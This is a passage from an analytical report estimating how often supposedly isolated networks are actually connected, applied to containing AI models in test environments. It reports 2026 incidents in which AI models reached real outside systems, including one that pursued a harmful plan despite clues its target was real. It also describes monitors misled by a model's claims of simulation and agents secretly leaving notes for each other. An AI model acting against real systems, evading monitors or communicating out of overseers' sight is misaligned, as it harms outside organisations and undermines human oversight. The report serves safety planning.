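Irregular's account also attributes the issue to "a single evaluation scenario", which is hard to reconcile with the three that Anthropic describes. One faulty network template shared by several exercises could explain the discrepancy, but the account focuses on the exercise with the matching name. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, says in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that a shared cause doesn't make several incidents into one. He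 also noticed that Irregular offers three explanations for the matching name: a human oversight, an obscure domain that an initial review missed, and the possibility that somebody registers a domain after the exercise is designed. Irregular proposes checking names again before each run, which would directly solve only the last of these.

Woodward's broadest complaint was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". That is a serious weakness in the main source on how the fault arose. Irregular has reason to withhold some details to protect the confidentiality of its customers and the affected organisations, but publishing the number of misconfigured environments would not identify anyone.

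The public list of affected customers may also be incomplete. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that on 7 August Irregular declined to say whether the fault had affected any others. By November, Google had been named as a fourth. EconoTimes relays a Wall Street Journal report that Google had confirmed a case from May, in which a Gemini model reached systems at three companies during a test that Irregular ran. The lack of a public report from a laboratory is therefore poor evidence that its tests were offline.

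Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to independently investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. The agreement runs for an initial eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. METR had not published its findings by early December 2026. Its access to Anthropic's records should help explain what the models did, but Irregular would have to provide the number of misconfigured environments across all customers.

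### Other 2026 cases that are easy to confuse with these

News coverage often groups the Irregular cases with two others in which AI models acted against outside systems, but of these, only the Irregular cases involved an unrecognised connection.

| Case | Was the model supposed to have internet access? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta | No | Isolation: an unrecognised connection existed and models used it |
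| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No | Isolation: models crossed the boundary through a permitted channel |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Limits on what the models did online |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in late July 2026. Staff had deliberately given the models internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. AISI found no resulting harm, and no model tried to break into the institute's other systems. The case doesn't count as an isolation failure of either kind because the intended boundary held.

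The AISI exercise is still useful as a measure of what models do with a connection. Models took unsanctioned action in 8% of the runs, about 1,900 times the rate of harmful use in Anthropic's review, which was about 4 per 100,000. Much of that gap arises because AISI counted failed attempts, all its runs were online, and an error in the instructions made the exercise appear unsolvable within the rules to some models. Rates also differed greatly between models. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions and apparently accounts for 9 of the 10 runs in which they occurred, which would be about a fifth of its 43 runs. Planners should therefore not use the rate from Anthropic's review as the chance that a capable model will misuse an open connection.

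AISI also discovered its problem much sooner. The behaviour began on 25 July, and on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. The monitoring examined network traffic, where an unexpected connection shows up, although it wasn't built to watch the exercise. The Irregular fault lasted for months while people relied on settings and reviewed transcripts afterwards. AISI resumed most of its testing around the start of October, after tightening its controls, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

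Anthropic, like Irregular, has configured test environments wrongly. When it reviewed its recent internal evaluations in August, it found "various sandboxing misconfigurations that models made use of" (a sandbox is an isolated computing environment). None led to a compromise of outside systems. Anthropic doesn't say how many it found, and some may not have involved the internet.

### Operational failure or the models' conduct

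In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training that should make a model behave as its developer intends. It had told the models that they were offline and asked them to attack a target, and they had used an open path rather than breaking through a barrier. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes a similar statement from Irregular that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also points out that no model had decided to break out.

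Others put more weight on what the models did once they were online. Martin observed that Irregular's description was at odds with Anthropic's statement that Mythos 5 had gone to "extensive lengths". Anthropic's September assessment, which withdrew the earlier judgement, contains the most detailed case for this view. The company now thinks its models reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real and pursued their task recklessly.

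Researchers took the computer output that Mythos 5 had seen during the incident and showed it to fresh copies of the model, one piece at a time. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs that the systems were real in only about 1% of its actions. It could evidently tell real systems from simulated ones, but it kept its original belief that everything was simulated.

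In another experiment, the researchers restarted the run just before the model committed to a harmful plan and added clues that the internet was real. The share of restarts in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it still went ahead roughly 45% of the time, about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from using its original route. This is strong evidence against the explanation that the model attacked real systems only because it had been given false information. It is weaker evidence about the other models. Opus 4.7 was much less likely to proceed when given clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The internal research model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real, although it usually carried on when researchers reran the scenario.

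Both views are compatible with the equation above. The operational view is about the share of runs with an open path, and the conduct view is about the chance of harm once a path is open. Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. The operational view is the relevant one for measuring how often isolation fails, because the connection existed regardless of what the models did with it.

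The harm from such a failure depends partly on how the models behave, which has improved only to a limited extent so far. In a simulated exercise modelled on the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. That difference would cut the harm from open paths by a factor of less than three, whereas a check that caught 19 out of 20 open paths would cut it by a factor of 20. Neither percentage predicts how the models would behave in ordinary tests, because the exercise was designed to tempt them and the newer ones took the harmful action only after stating that the environment was simulated.

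A model's false belief that it is offline can also mislead the software that supervises it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after a run and look for sabotage or recklessness. The monitors caught the other incidents but would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's repeated claims that it was in a simulation misled them. Testing the network connection avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on what the model believes.

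## How often isolation fails and by which routes

About 30% of the industrial networks that operators believe are air-gapped probably have an outside connection. For the most protected systems at American nuclear plants, the figure is probably nearer 3%. For classified networks and AI test environments, the evidence supports little more than a guess. All these estimates depend on a few cases, which the table compares.

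| System | Operator's belief | Finding | Number examined | Route | Exposure time | Who discovered it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American water utilities, 2026 | Not recorded | Controllers directly online at about 7% | 50,000 (assumed) | Mobile modems | Unknown | Internet scanners |
| American companies, up to 2011 | No connection, as McGurk later recalled | Links to the office network at every site | "Hundreds" | Not broken down | Unknown | Government assessors |
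| Industrial networks, 2020 | Air gap | Outside connections at 33% | Not published | Monitoring links in one described case | Unknown | Hired assessors |
| Davis-Besse, 2003 | A firewall protected the network | A consultant's line behind the firewall | 1 | Maintenance link | Days to years | Nobody until a worm used it |
| Protected systems at American nuclear plants | Isolated | No public evidence of a connection | 55 plants, a few systems at each | – | – | – |
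| South Korean military intranet, 2016 | Physically separate | A link to the internet | 1 | Probably a maintenance link | Over a year, according to one lawmaker | Investigators, after an intrusion |
| American election systems, 2018–2019 | Offline, in some counties | 35 firewalls online | 89 customers with modems | Permitted channel left open | Up to a year or more | Outside researchers |
| Natanz enrichment plant | Air gap | Stuxnet | 1 | Contractors' drives or laptops | About a year | A security company in Belarus |
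| AI test environments, 2026 | No internet access | Open paths in at least three scenarios | 141,006 runs in the first review | Misconfiguration | About six months | Anthropic, after another laboratory's disclosure |

No row has enough data to calculate P(C | B), the chance that a system is connected given that its operator believes it isn't. The 2020 inspections lack a sample size, the AI review lacks a count of runs with an open path, and it is uncertain whether the counties believed their election systems were disconnected.

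### What the cases have in common

In South Korea and in the American counties, links intended for brief use stayed open. Choe and Lee see this as part of a wider pattern in South Korean breaches. They list four causes, including the contact points organisations need to move data between separated networks and the exceptions staff make for particular transfers. They conclude that the problem is management rather than technology, and recommend checking the contact points regularly.

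Contractors often set up a boundary that the operator then relied on without testing. This happened with the election firewalls and the AI test environments, and a consultant's line bypassed the firewall at Davis-Besse. An operator who knows about one link may also miss others. Johnson (2007), in *Trends in security incidents in the SCADA and process industries*, describes a site where managers believed there was one pathway into the control system and a survey found 17. The case doesn't count towards P(C | B) because the managers weren't claiming an air gap.

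Few organisations routinely test whether their network boundaries work. In the SANS Institute's 2026 survey of industrial security, only 14% of a small group of security leaders reported routine technical validation, such as searching for intruders or staging controlled attacks. *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (Zorz, 2026) reports that every leader who answered expected the plant to keep running if an intruder took over the office network, and 38% expected it to run indefinitely on disconnected control systems. The 696 practitioners in the main survey were much less confident. Only 15% said they could run critical processes by hand for more than 48 hours, and 40% didn't know. Running by hand is harder than running disconnected, so the answers don't conflict directly, but they are a reason to ask engineers as well as managers whether a network is isolated.

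Outsiders or intruders revealed most of the connections in the table. This is partly a selection effect, because operators who find a stray modem usually remove it without telling anyone. In the 2026 survey, dedicated detection systems for industrial networks detected 38% of incidents, more than any other method, so operators with the right tools do find intruders themselves. These tools are less useful for finding an idle link, which produces little traffic, and many operators don't have them. According to WaterISAC, none of the water utilities that hired one large security company in 2021 and 2022 could see what was happening on their control networks.

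### Where the cases differ

Strict rules may reduce the damage from intrusions more than the number of intrusions. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), the previous year's SANS survey, found that regulated sites had roughly the same incident rate as others but about half the financial losses and safety impacts. Regulated sites may also notice a larger share of their incidents, in which case their true rate is lower than that of other sites. The comparison is weak evidence about nuclear plants, because 58% of respondents had at least one facility under mandatory security rules, and most of those rules are presumably looser than the NRC's.

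The cases can't show how much physical one-way hardware contributes to isolation, because the nuclear plants that use it also have inspectors, change slowly and have few reasons to connect to other networks.

Reasons to connect probably explain more of the difference than rules or hardware do. Factory managers want production figures in the office, election officials want early results, and test environments need software packages, but a reactor's protection system needs very little from outside. In a 2005 survey of control engineers that Johnson cites, 47.5% said their automation network had a link to the business network, 42.5% a direct internet connection and 35% a dial-up modem. Only 17.5% reported no outside connection. The percentages fit a sample of about 40 people, so the 17.5% would be seven engineers, with a 95% confidence interval from 7% to 33%. Even in 2005, those who claimed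 an air gap were a minority, and they may have been more careful than the rest or less well informed.

Some connections serve no business purpose. Claroty's *New Research Uncovers Tens of Thousands of Consumer Devices* (2026) reports game consoles, entertainment devices and connected cars on industrial, healthcare and commercial networks, based on an analysis of 45 million devices at 30,000 sites. A car with its own mobile link could connect a plant network to the outside, but the finding doesn't show how many did.

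### One estimate worked through

The estimate for ordinary industrial sites starts from Dragos (2023), which gives 33% as the share of supposedly air-gapped networks that were connected, for 2020. The sample is assumed to be 12 networks, four of them connected.

The calculation also needs a prior, which states how likely each possible prevalence seemed before the inspections. A convenient form is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has an average of a / (a + b). If inspectors then find connections in k of n networks, the updated distribution is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), and the expected prevalence becomes

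(a + k) / (a + b + n).

Someone with no prior view can treat every prevalence from 0 to 100% as equally likely, which is a Beta(1, 1) prior. Finding four connected networks out of 12 updates this to Beta(5, 9). The expected prevalence is then 36% (5/14), and the true value has a 95% probability of lying between 14% and 61%.

Another reader might think that operators who claim an air gap are usually right, and start from Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 10%. Updating on the same inspections gives Beta(5, 17), with an expected prevalence of 23% (5/22) and a 95% range from 8% to 42%. The table also includes a third prior, for a reader who takes McGurk's testimony almost literally, and a larger sample with the same proportion.

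| Prior | Expected prevalence before | After 4 of 12 | After 10 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1): no view | 50% | 36% | 34% |
| Beta(1, 9): air gaps are usually real | 10% | 23% | 28% |
| Beta(9, 1): air gaps are usually false | 90% | 59% | 48% |

With 12 networks, the estimate ranges from 23% to 59% depending on the prior, and with 30 it ranges from 28% to 48%. Publishing the sample size would therefore make the estimate considerably more useful, even without new inspections.

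The formula doesn't correct for selection or for connections the inspectors missed. The working estimate of 30% is between the first two results because McGurk's figures, which counted links to the office network, are a poor basis for a prior about outside connections.

### Estimates by type of system

In the next table, low confidence means that one good new data set could easily double or halve the estimate, and very low confidence means that it could change the estimate fivefold.

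| Type of system | Prevalence | Plausible range | Main evidence | Likely bias | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary industrial networks | 30% | 10–70% | A third of supposed air gaps failed in the 2020 inspections | Unclear | Low |
| Most protected systems at strictly regulated plants | 3% | Under 1% to 15% | No public evidence of a connection at 55 American plants | Too low | Low |
| Classified networks | 5% | 1–20% | One South Korean link, open for about an eighth of eight years | Unclear | Very low |
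| AI test environments, first half of 2026 | 10% | 1–50% | At least three open scenarios at one contractor | Unclear | Very low |

The industrial figure covers private and indirect links as well as direct exposure to the public internet. It could be too high or too low because of how the inspected companies were selected.

The nuclear estimate is too low if the NRC's unpublished findings include an outside connection to the most protected systems, or if inspectors missed one. The upper end of the range is close to the 14% bound for 20 independent plants. The forgotten connections described in the Chatham House study are a reason not to apply the estimate to nuclear plants in general.

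The estimate for classified networks depends on how typical the South Korean intranet was. If a tenth of comparable networks had one such link during an eight-year period, and it stayed open for a year, prevalence would be 0.1 × 1/8, or 1.3%. If half of them had one, it would be 6%. The South Korean case is public because intruders used the link, so it overstates the typical rate, but secrecy hides an unknown number of other cases. A military intranet with tens of thousands of computers also has many more places for a stray cable than a pumping station does, and a single cable is enough to count the whole network as connected.

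The AI figure, which is a share of environments rather than of runs, is the weakest. It is roughly midway, on a logarithmic scale, between 3%, the rate if the contractor supplied a hundred scenarios, and 30%, the rate if it supplied ten. The contractor's customers came to attention because something had gone wrong, so the rate may be lower at other developers. But the reviewers searched mainly for harm, so they could have missed environments where the path was open and no model misused it. The contractor has since corrected the fault, so the rate in December 2026 is probably lower.

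The formula linking prevalence to exposure time gives a rough check on the nuclear estimate. If a connection lasts a year on average, a prevalence of 3% means that an isolated nuclear plant goes about 32 years before gaining one. At a prevalence of 30%, an industrial network goes a little over two years, and both intervals are believable.

Averaging the four figures would be misleading because they measure different things: networks, plants, shares of time and test environments. Factories also vastly outnumber classified networks, so a weighted average would essentially be the industrial estimate. American election offices, at about 15%, don't belong to any of the four groups.

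### How intruders got in: the early incident database

To learn which connections intruders use, we need records of incidents rather than prevalence figures. The oldest systematic record is a database of industrial incidents that the British Columbia Institute of Technology compiled from public accounts and private reports by member companies. In *The Myths and Facts behind Cyber Security Risks for Industrial Control Systems*, Byres and Lowe analysed its contents up to 2003. The institute had investigated 41 incidents and rejected seven as hoaxes or urban legends.

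Of 25 incidents that came from outside the company, 36% entered through the internet and 20% through a dial-up modem. Virtual private networks, telephone-company networks and wireless systems accounted for 8% each, and a trusted third party's connection and a remote part of the control network for 4% each. The other 12% came in remotely by an unknown route. With so few incidents, even the ranking is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 18% to 57% for the internet (nine incidents) and 7% to 41% for modems (five incidents).

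The business network was the entry point in 43% of the 14 internal incidents, an operator screen in 29%, physical access to the equipment in 21% and a laptop in 7%. The two groups total 39 incidents, five more than the 34 left after hoaxes were excluded, so some incidents may appear in both.

Closing only the most common route would still have left control systems exposed to the Slammer worm, which reached four in the database by four different routes: the contractor's line at Davis-Besse, a virtual private network at a power company, a laptop at an oil company and a dial-up modem at a paper mill. The worm also disrupted another power company without any malicious code crossing the company's boundary. That company sent control traffic over leased lines that it believed were secure, but its provider carried those lines and ordinary internet traffic on the same backbone. The worm flooded the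 backbone and blocked the traffic to the substations.

Byres and Lowe cite operators of similar crime databases who estimate that they collect fewer than one incident in ten. This distorts the shares if companies report some types of incident more often than others. They probably do, because a worm that stops a plant on the same day as thousands of other computers is easy to recognise, whereas an infected drive may cause a fault that nobody connects with security.

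A later analysis, which Johnson summarises, covers 47 remote incidents from 2002 to 2006 and names the business network as a major source. The change from the earlier analysis is partly due to classification, because the earlier one listed the business network only among internal incidents, while the later one counted it as a remote entry point.

### The SANS surveys of 2025 and 2026

Of the 330 respondents to the 2025 survey, 22%, or about 73 organisations, reported an incident in their industrial systems in the past year. Half of these reported unauthorised access from outside, and 38% reported ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files so that attackers can demand payment.

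Christopher says half of the incidents began with external access. The survey question doesn't quite support this, because it asked about types of incident, not about what came first. The shares for all types add up to 241%, so a typical respondent must have chosen two or three. OPSWAT, a security company that sponsored the survey, said the access was "often through third-party remote maintenance", according to *Number of ICS/OT Cyber Incidents Raises Alarms*. That would point to maintenance links, but "often" can't be converted into a share of incidents.

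In 2026 the proportion with an incident rose to 34%. *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) lists the most common types as ransomware and the theft of logins shared between office and industrial systems, at 31% each. The rise of 12 percentage points is about four times its standard error, so chance alone doesn't explain it, although the two groups of respondents may differ. The 2026 proportion is about 1.5 times the earlier one, less than the 1.7 times that Zorz reports.

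The surveys can't show whether external access became less common. The 2025 list had no category for shared logins, so respondents could have put the same kind of intrusion under external access in 2025 and under stolen logins a year later.

Neither survey measures exposure time, which is how long a connection has been open. They measure how soon after the compromise an incident was detected. The share detected within 24 hours was 49% in 2025 and 41% in 2026, and in 2025 another 17% took more than a month. The connection may have been open for years before the intruder got in. Detection within a day is still valuable, but it doesn't reduce the number of undiscovered connections.

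### Why surveys, scans and case studies disagree

A single intrusion can support several different rankings of routes. For example, an office worker might open an infected attachment. The intruder might then steal a password that also works on the plant's network, log in through the remote-access service, take over an engineer's workstation and encrypt the control servers.

- A survey that asks how the intruder first got in will record a compromise of the office network. In a SANS survey of this kind, 58% of respondents named such compromises as a leading initial route, according to CPO Magazine's *When IT Becomes the Threat*.
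- A survey that asks where the infection of the industrial systems started may record the workstation. In a 2022 survey reported by Security Magazine, 35% of the organisations with a breach gave this answer, up from 18% a year earlier.
- The 2025 SANS survey would record external access and ransomware, and the 2026 survey a stolen login and ransomware.
- An incident response company will record the remote-access service. Dragos reports that 73% of all the cases it has ever handled involved stolen logins for a virtual private network or a jump host (an intermediate computer through which remote users must pass).

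All these answers would be correct. They describe different steps, so their percentages can't be added together or averaged.

Scanners detect none of those steps. Their results rank modems, remote-access services and building controls highest, and can't include a USB drive. The ranking also depends on what is counted. Palo Alto Networks' *OT Leaders Share Unique Insights on the Industrial Risk Landscape* (2026) reports nearly 20 million exposed devices and services on about 1.77 million addresses, or about 11 per address, so an address with dozens of services affects the ranking far more than one with a single modem.

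Inventories taken from inside networks show another weakness, which is that industrial devices are often not separated from other devices. *Network Segmentation Failures Expand the Corporate Attack Surface* (Muncaster, 2026) covers 47,700 network segments, groups of devices that can usually reach each other freely. Only 13% of the segments with industrial devices contained nothing else. This shows how easily an intruder could move from an office computer to a controller, but not whether the segment had a path to the internet.

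Collections of published attack code produce another ranking. Duque Antón and colleagues counted 84 remote exploits for industrial controllers and 12 that need prior access to the machine. That ratio reflects what researchers choose to write and publish, so it does not mean that seven out of eight intrusions are remote.

Case studies over-represent surprising routes, such as forgotten connectors and infected drives. A break-in with a stolen password rarely becomes a famous case, even if such break-ins happen every week.

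### Estimated shares of the routes

Each route's share of the failures depends on whether the question is how unrecognised connections arise or how intruders get into control networks. Five cases bear clearly on the first question. In three of them (Davis-Besse, the South Korean intranet and the gas company inspected in 2020), the connection was a maintenance or monitoring link. In the election systems, a permitted channel stayed open, and the AI test environments were misconfigured. Maintenance or monitoring links therefore account for 60% of these cases, with a 95% confidence interval from 15% to 95%.

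Incident response and survey data suggest that about 60% of intrusions come through permitted channels, mostly stolen logins and known links to the office network. About 10% is a reasonable figure for removable media, since estimates from IBM, Honeywell and the US government's response team range from under 1% to 29%. The remaining 30% come through forgotten maintenance links and equipment exposed by mistake, which the surveys don't separate.

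| Route | Unrecognised connections | Intrusions into control networks |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance links | 60% | 30%, together with misconfiguration |
| Misconfiguration | 20% | Included above |
| Permitted channels | 20% | 60% |
| Removable media | None, by definition | 10% |

Confidence is low for the right-hand column and very low for the left. The right-hand column describes control networks in general, and most owners probably knew their networks were connected. A network with a real air gap has no remote-access service for an intruder to log in to, so removable media will account for nearly all the crossings. All 17 malware families that ESET found crossing air gaps used removable media.

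## What the rates mean for planning AI containment

A developer who runs many AI test environments should expect some of them to be online by mistake, even if each one is fairly reliable. If 2% of environments have an unrecognised connection and the faults are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 has such a connection is about 64%. The chance is much lower if the environments share a template, but then one fault can connect all of them. Frequent checks also reduce the chance, as long as they cover every network path.

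### What the isolation is for

Developers isolate AI systems either to stop a model from acting on the outside world or to stop outsiders from stealing it.

Proposals to confine programs are older than modern AI. In 1973 the computer scientist Butler Lampson asked how to prevent an ordinary program from passing its user's data to anybody else. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom applied a similar idea to an advanced AI that affects the world only by answering questions. They judged it safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 2010 that a perfectly sealed AI would be pointless, since nobody could learn anything from it.

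*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) is closer to current practice. It argues that careful developers will want to test a powerful system before using it, and that they need a container for the tests because the tests may be dangerous. By 2026 developers had such containers but had underestimated the danger. Anthropic acknowledged in July that a hacking exercise can appear low-risk because everything inside it is fictional.

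*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the American research institute RAND, is the best-known plan for preventing the theft of weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Anyone who copies them can run the model. The paper defines five security levels by the attackers each should withstand, from amateurs at level 1 to the highest-priority operations of the most capable states at level 5. Level 5 involves keeping weights on a completely isolated network, which is hard to combine with serving customers over the internet. Dan Lahav, one of the co-authors, is the chief executive of Irregular, whose configuration error shows that experts in security planning can still make such mistakes.

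In 2025 Google DeepMind used RAND's levels as a reference in its safety framework, and Anthropic introduced limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. Such a limit gives defenders more time to find an open path, but this helps only if they look for one. At the South Korean intruders' pace of about 4.8 gigabytes a day, a terabyte of weights would take about seven months to copy. Monthly checks would probably find the path before then, but the South Korean link reportedly stayed open for more than a year.

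The laboratories' safety frameworks tie precautions to what a model can do. In August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, a model then in development, had reached Critical, the highest threshold in its Preparedness Framework, for cybersecurity. The company took measures that included isolating test environments and restricting network access. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the policy had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, the company was already rewriting the policy, most of which dates from 2023. Anthropic's equivalent policy had no threshold for offensive hacking at the time.

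Thresholds only determine when a developer should isolate a model. The models in Irregular's tests were already supposed to be offline, so a stricter threshold would not have blocked their network access.

### What carries over from industrial systems

There is good reason to think test environments should stay isolated much more reliably than factories. A factory gains connections because the business needs them, and nobody can shut it down and rewire it every week. A developer can build a test environment from a written specification, test it, use it for a day and delete it. A script can try to cross every intended boundary in minutes, whereas American nuclear inspectors spend about 70 hours on three systems.

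Laboratories may build environments faster than they can check them, as Anthropic was doing by spring 2026 with environments for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success at tasks. In April the company froze changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks, misconfiguration and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. This shows how common faults can be in environments built quickly, though it doesn't measure how many had internet access. Human reviewers had also dismissed some correct warnings as false alarms, so an automated check doesn't help much if people can easily overrule it.

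Most test environments also can't have a true air gap, because the model usually runs on other computers and exchanges messages with the environment through an API. Anthropic's new rules for outside testers allow no other outside connection. A developer who removes every unrecognised connection still has to defend this one. OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face through a permitted channel, which a search for forgotten links would not have flagged.

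The largest difference from industry is that a capable model may look for a connection to the outside. A pump controller doesn't search for a modem that a contractor left behind, so an industrial connection can stay unused for years. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, models with internet access took unsanctioned actions in about 8% of runs. At that rate, at least one such action would be almost certain in 100 independent runs in an open environment. At a rate of 1 in 235, which is compatible with Anthropic's first review, the chance would be about 35%.

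Runs may not be independent either. Forlini reports that OpenAI's agents had left notes for one another for months before the Hugging Face incident, without employees knowing. If one copy of a model can pass on what it finds, a single discovery could affect many later runs.

| Earlier estimate | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 30% of supposedly air-gapped industrial networks connected | No | Plants collect links over many years |
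| 3% for the most protected nuclear systems | As a target, not a forecast | Nuclear systems change much more slowly |
| Links that stay open for months or years | For permanent infrastructure | Computing clusters and shared servers outlast individual tests |
| 9% of industrial sites a year with malware on a drive | Only for physically offline data centres | Most test environments receive files over a network |
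| How often outsiders use an open path | No | The model is already inside |
| 10% of AI test environments connected | As a rough starting point | It comes from one contractor, before it corrected the fault |

Weight storage is more like a military intranet than a test environment. It is permanent, many people need access to it, and the main threat is an outsider. The South Korean case is therefore more relevant to protecting weights than to running a two-day test.

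### Fifty environments and one template

The calculation for independent faults is

1 − (1 − 0.02)⁵⁰ = 1 − 0.364 = 64%.

If each environment has a 10% chance of being connected, which is the working estimate, the chance that at least one of 50 is connected is 99.5%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a rate of about 0.1% or less per environment. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is that low would take nearly 3,000 independent inspections that found no connection. The 55 American nuclear plants are too few to provide that many. An AI laboratory could run 3,000 checks in a day, but they would not be independent if all the environments came from the same template.

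Suppose that all 50 environments are copies of one template, which has a 2% chance of containing an open path. The chance that at least one environment is connected is 2%, but if one is connected, all 50 are. The average number of connected environments is one, the same as if each environment independently had a 2% chance of being connected.

Real environments lie between these extremes, because they share some settings and staff change others for each test. Reliability engineers often handle this with a factor β, the share of each component's risk that comes from a common cause. If p is the risk per environment, the chance of at least one connection among 50 is approximately

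1 − (1 − βp)(1 − (1 − β)p)⁵⁰.

| Share of the risk that comes from the template (β) | At least one of 50 connected | All 50 connected |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 60% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 40% | 1% |
| 90% | 11% | 1.8% |
| 100% | 2% | 2% |

The 2026 incidents suggest that the share of isolation failures with a common cause can be high. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular confirmed the breaches at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google were part of the same issue. The four disclosures should therefore count as closer to one observation than to four when estimating a failure rate.

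Spreading the work over several contractors doesn't necessarily reduce the risk. With four contractors, each with its own template and a 2% chance of a fault, the chance that at least one template has a fault is 7.8%, compared with 2% for a single contractor. But a fault in one template would open only about a quarter of the environments.

Whether that trade is worthwhile depends on the kind of harm. If the worst outcome is that a model's weights leak, one open environment may do as much damage as 50, and a single well-checked template is better. If the harm grows with the number of organisations a model attacks, spreading the work limits the worst case. A single template is also easier to repair, since one correction fixes every copy.

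### What frequent checks buy

The formula prevalence = D / (U + D) applies directly to a permanent test environment. The table assumes that U, the average time before a clean environment gains a connection, is 200 days. D, the average exposure, is half the interval between checks if faults appear at random and a check always finds them.

| How staff discover the connection | Average exposure | Share of time connected |
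|---|---|---|
| By chance after six months, roughly as in 2026 | 180 days | 47% |
| Monthly check | 15 days | 7.0% |
| Weekly check | 3.5 days | 1.7% |
| Daily check | 12 hours | 0.25% |

Moving from chance discovery to daily checks cuts prevalence by a factor of nearly 200. A check that misses half of the open paths at random is still useful, because the next check may find the ones it missed. If weekly checks missed half, the average exposure would rise from 3.5 days to 10.5, and prevalence would rise to 5%.

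A check that always misses the same type of path is much less useful. Suppose that daily checks find four-fifths of faults but can never see the remaining fifth, which last six months. The average exposure is then

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 180 = 36.4 days,

and prevalence is 15%. Hourly checks would barely change it. Once checks are daily, a developer gains far more from covering every machine and every permitted channel than from checking more often.

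Irregular works so fast that a whole set of tests can fit between two weekly checks. For environments that exist only for one test, the useful check is the one just before the test starts. If 2% of new environments have an open path and the check catches 19 out of 20 of them, then 0.1% start the test connected. The chance that at least one of 50 environments starts connected falls from 64% to about 5%, if the misses are independent.

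An isolation check before a test can't detect a network path that opens later, and harm can follow quickly. The malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published reached 15 outside systems in the hour or so it was online. Anyone testing a capable model therefore also needs monitoring that can interrupt the test.

### What changed after the 2026 incidents

OpenAI first stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each workload separately. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. On 18 August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and a significant number of other workloads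 were waiting to move to more secure environments.

The new network controls are supposed to prevent any single compromised workload or supporting service from opening a path to the internet. The company is also using its models to test the boundaries continuously and removing shared services that might be vulnerable. Removing them addresses the common-cause problem, because a shared service can expose every environment that uses it.

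OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. It has not published the full cost of the pause and the engineering work, but experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million. These costs can't all be attributed to failed isolation, since OpenAI told reporters that the safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident and it was also preparing for Astra.

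Anthropic resumed its cybersecurity tests with new controls and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Before the July disclosures, it had already done much to harden its own systems, such as blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. From April it temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. But in this effort it overlooked evaluations, especially those that contractors ran. Its defences, like FirstEnergy's firewall at Davis-Besse, were in the wrong place to stop the failure that occurred.

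The rules Anthropic now asks outside testers to follow target that failure more directly. Tests should have no internet access by default, and the tester should verify this before every evaluation. The tester should also have the model check the environment for weaknesses under close human supervision, and confirm that the exercise has a solution, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look outside the test environment.

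One of the rules, which takes almost no effort to follow, is that testers should tell a model that it must not use the internet, rather than that it has no internet access. If the isolation fails, the statement about access becomes false and may mislead the model, while the instruction still applies. The instruction would not stop a model that ignores instructions, but it removes an excuse that featured in the 2026 incidents.

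OpenAI's monitoring can take longer to stop a model than Anthropic's. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system flagging a concern. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a critical alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Together, these steps could take an hour, about as long as the malicious package was online. Fortune (2026) describes the pause as automatic, but OpenAI describes it as a step its teams take. Anthropic's live monitors block suspicious actions before they take effect, and the company found that they reliably caught the behaviour from its earlier incidents. That is encouraging, although Anthropic developed the monitors with those incidents in mind.

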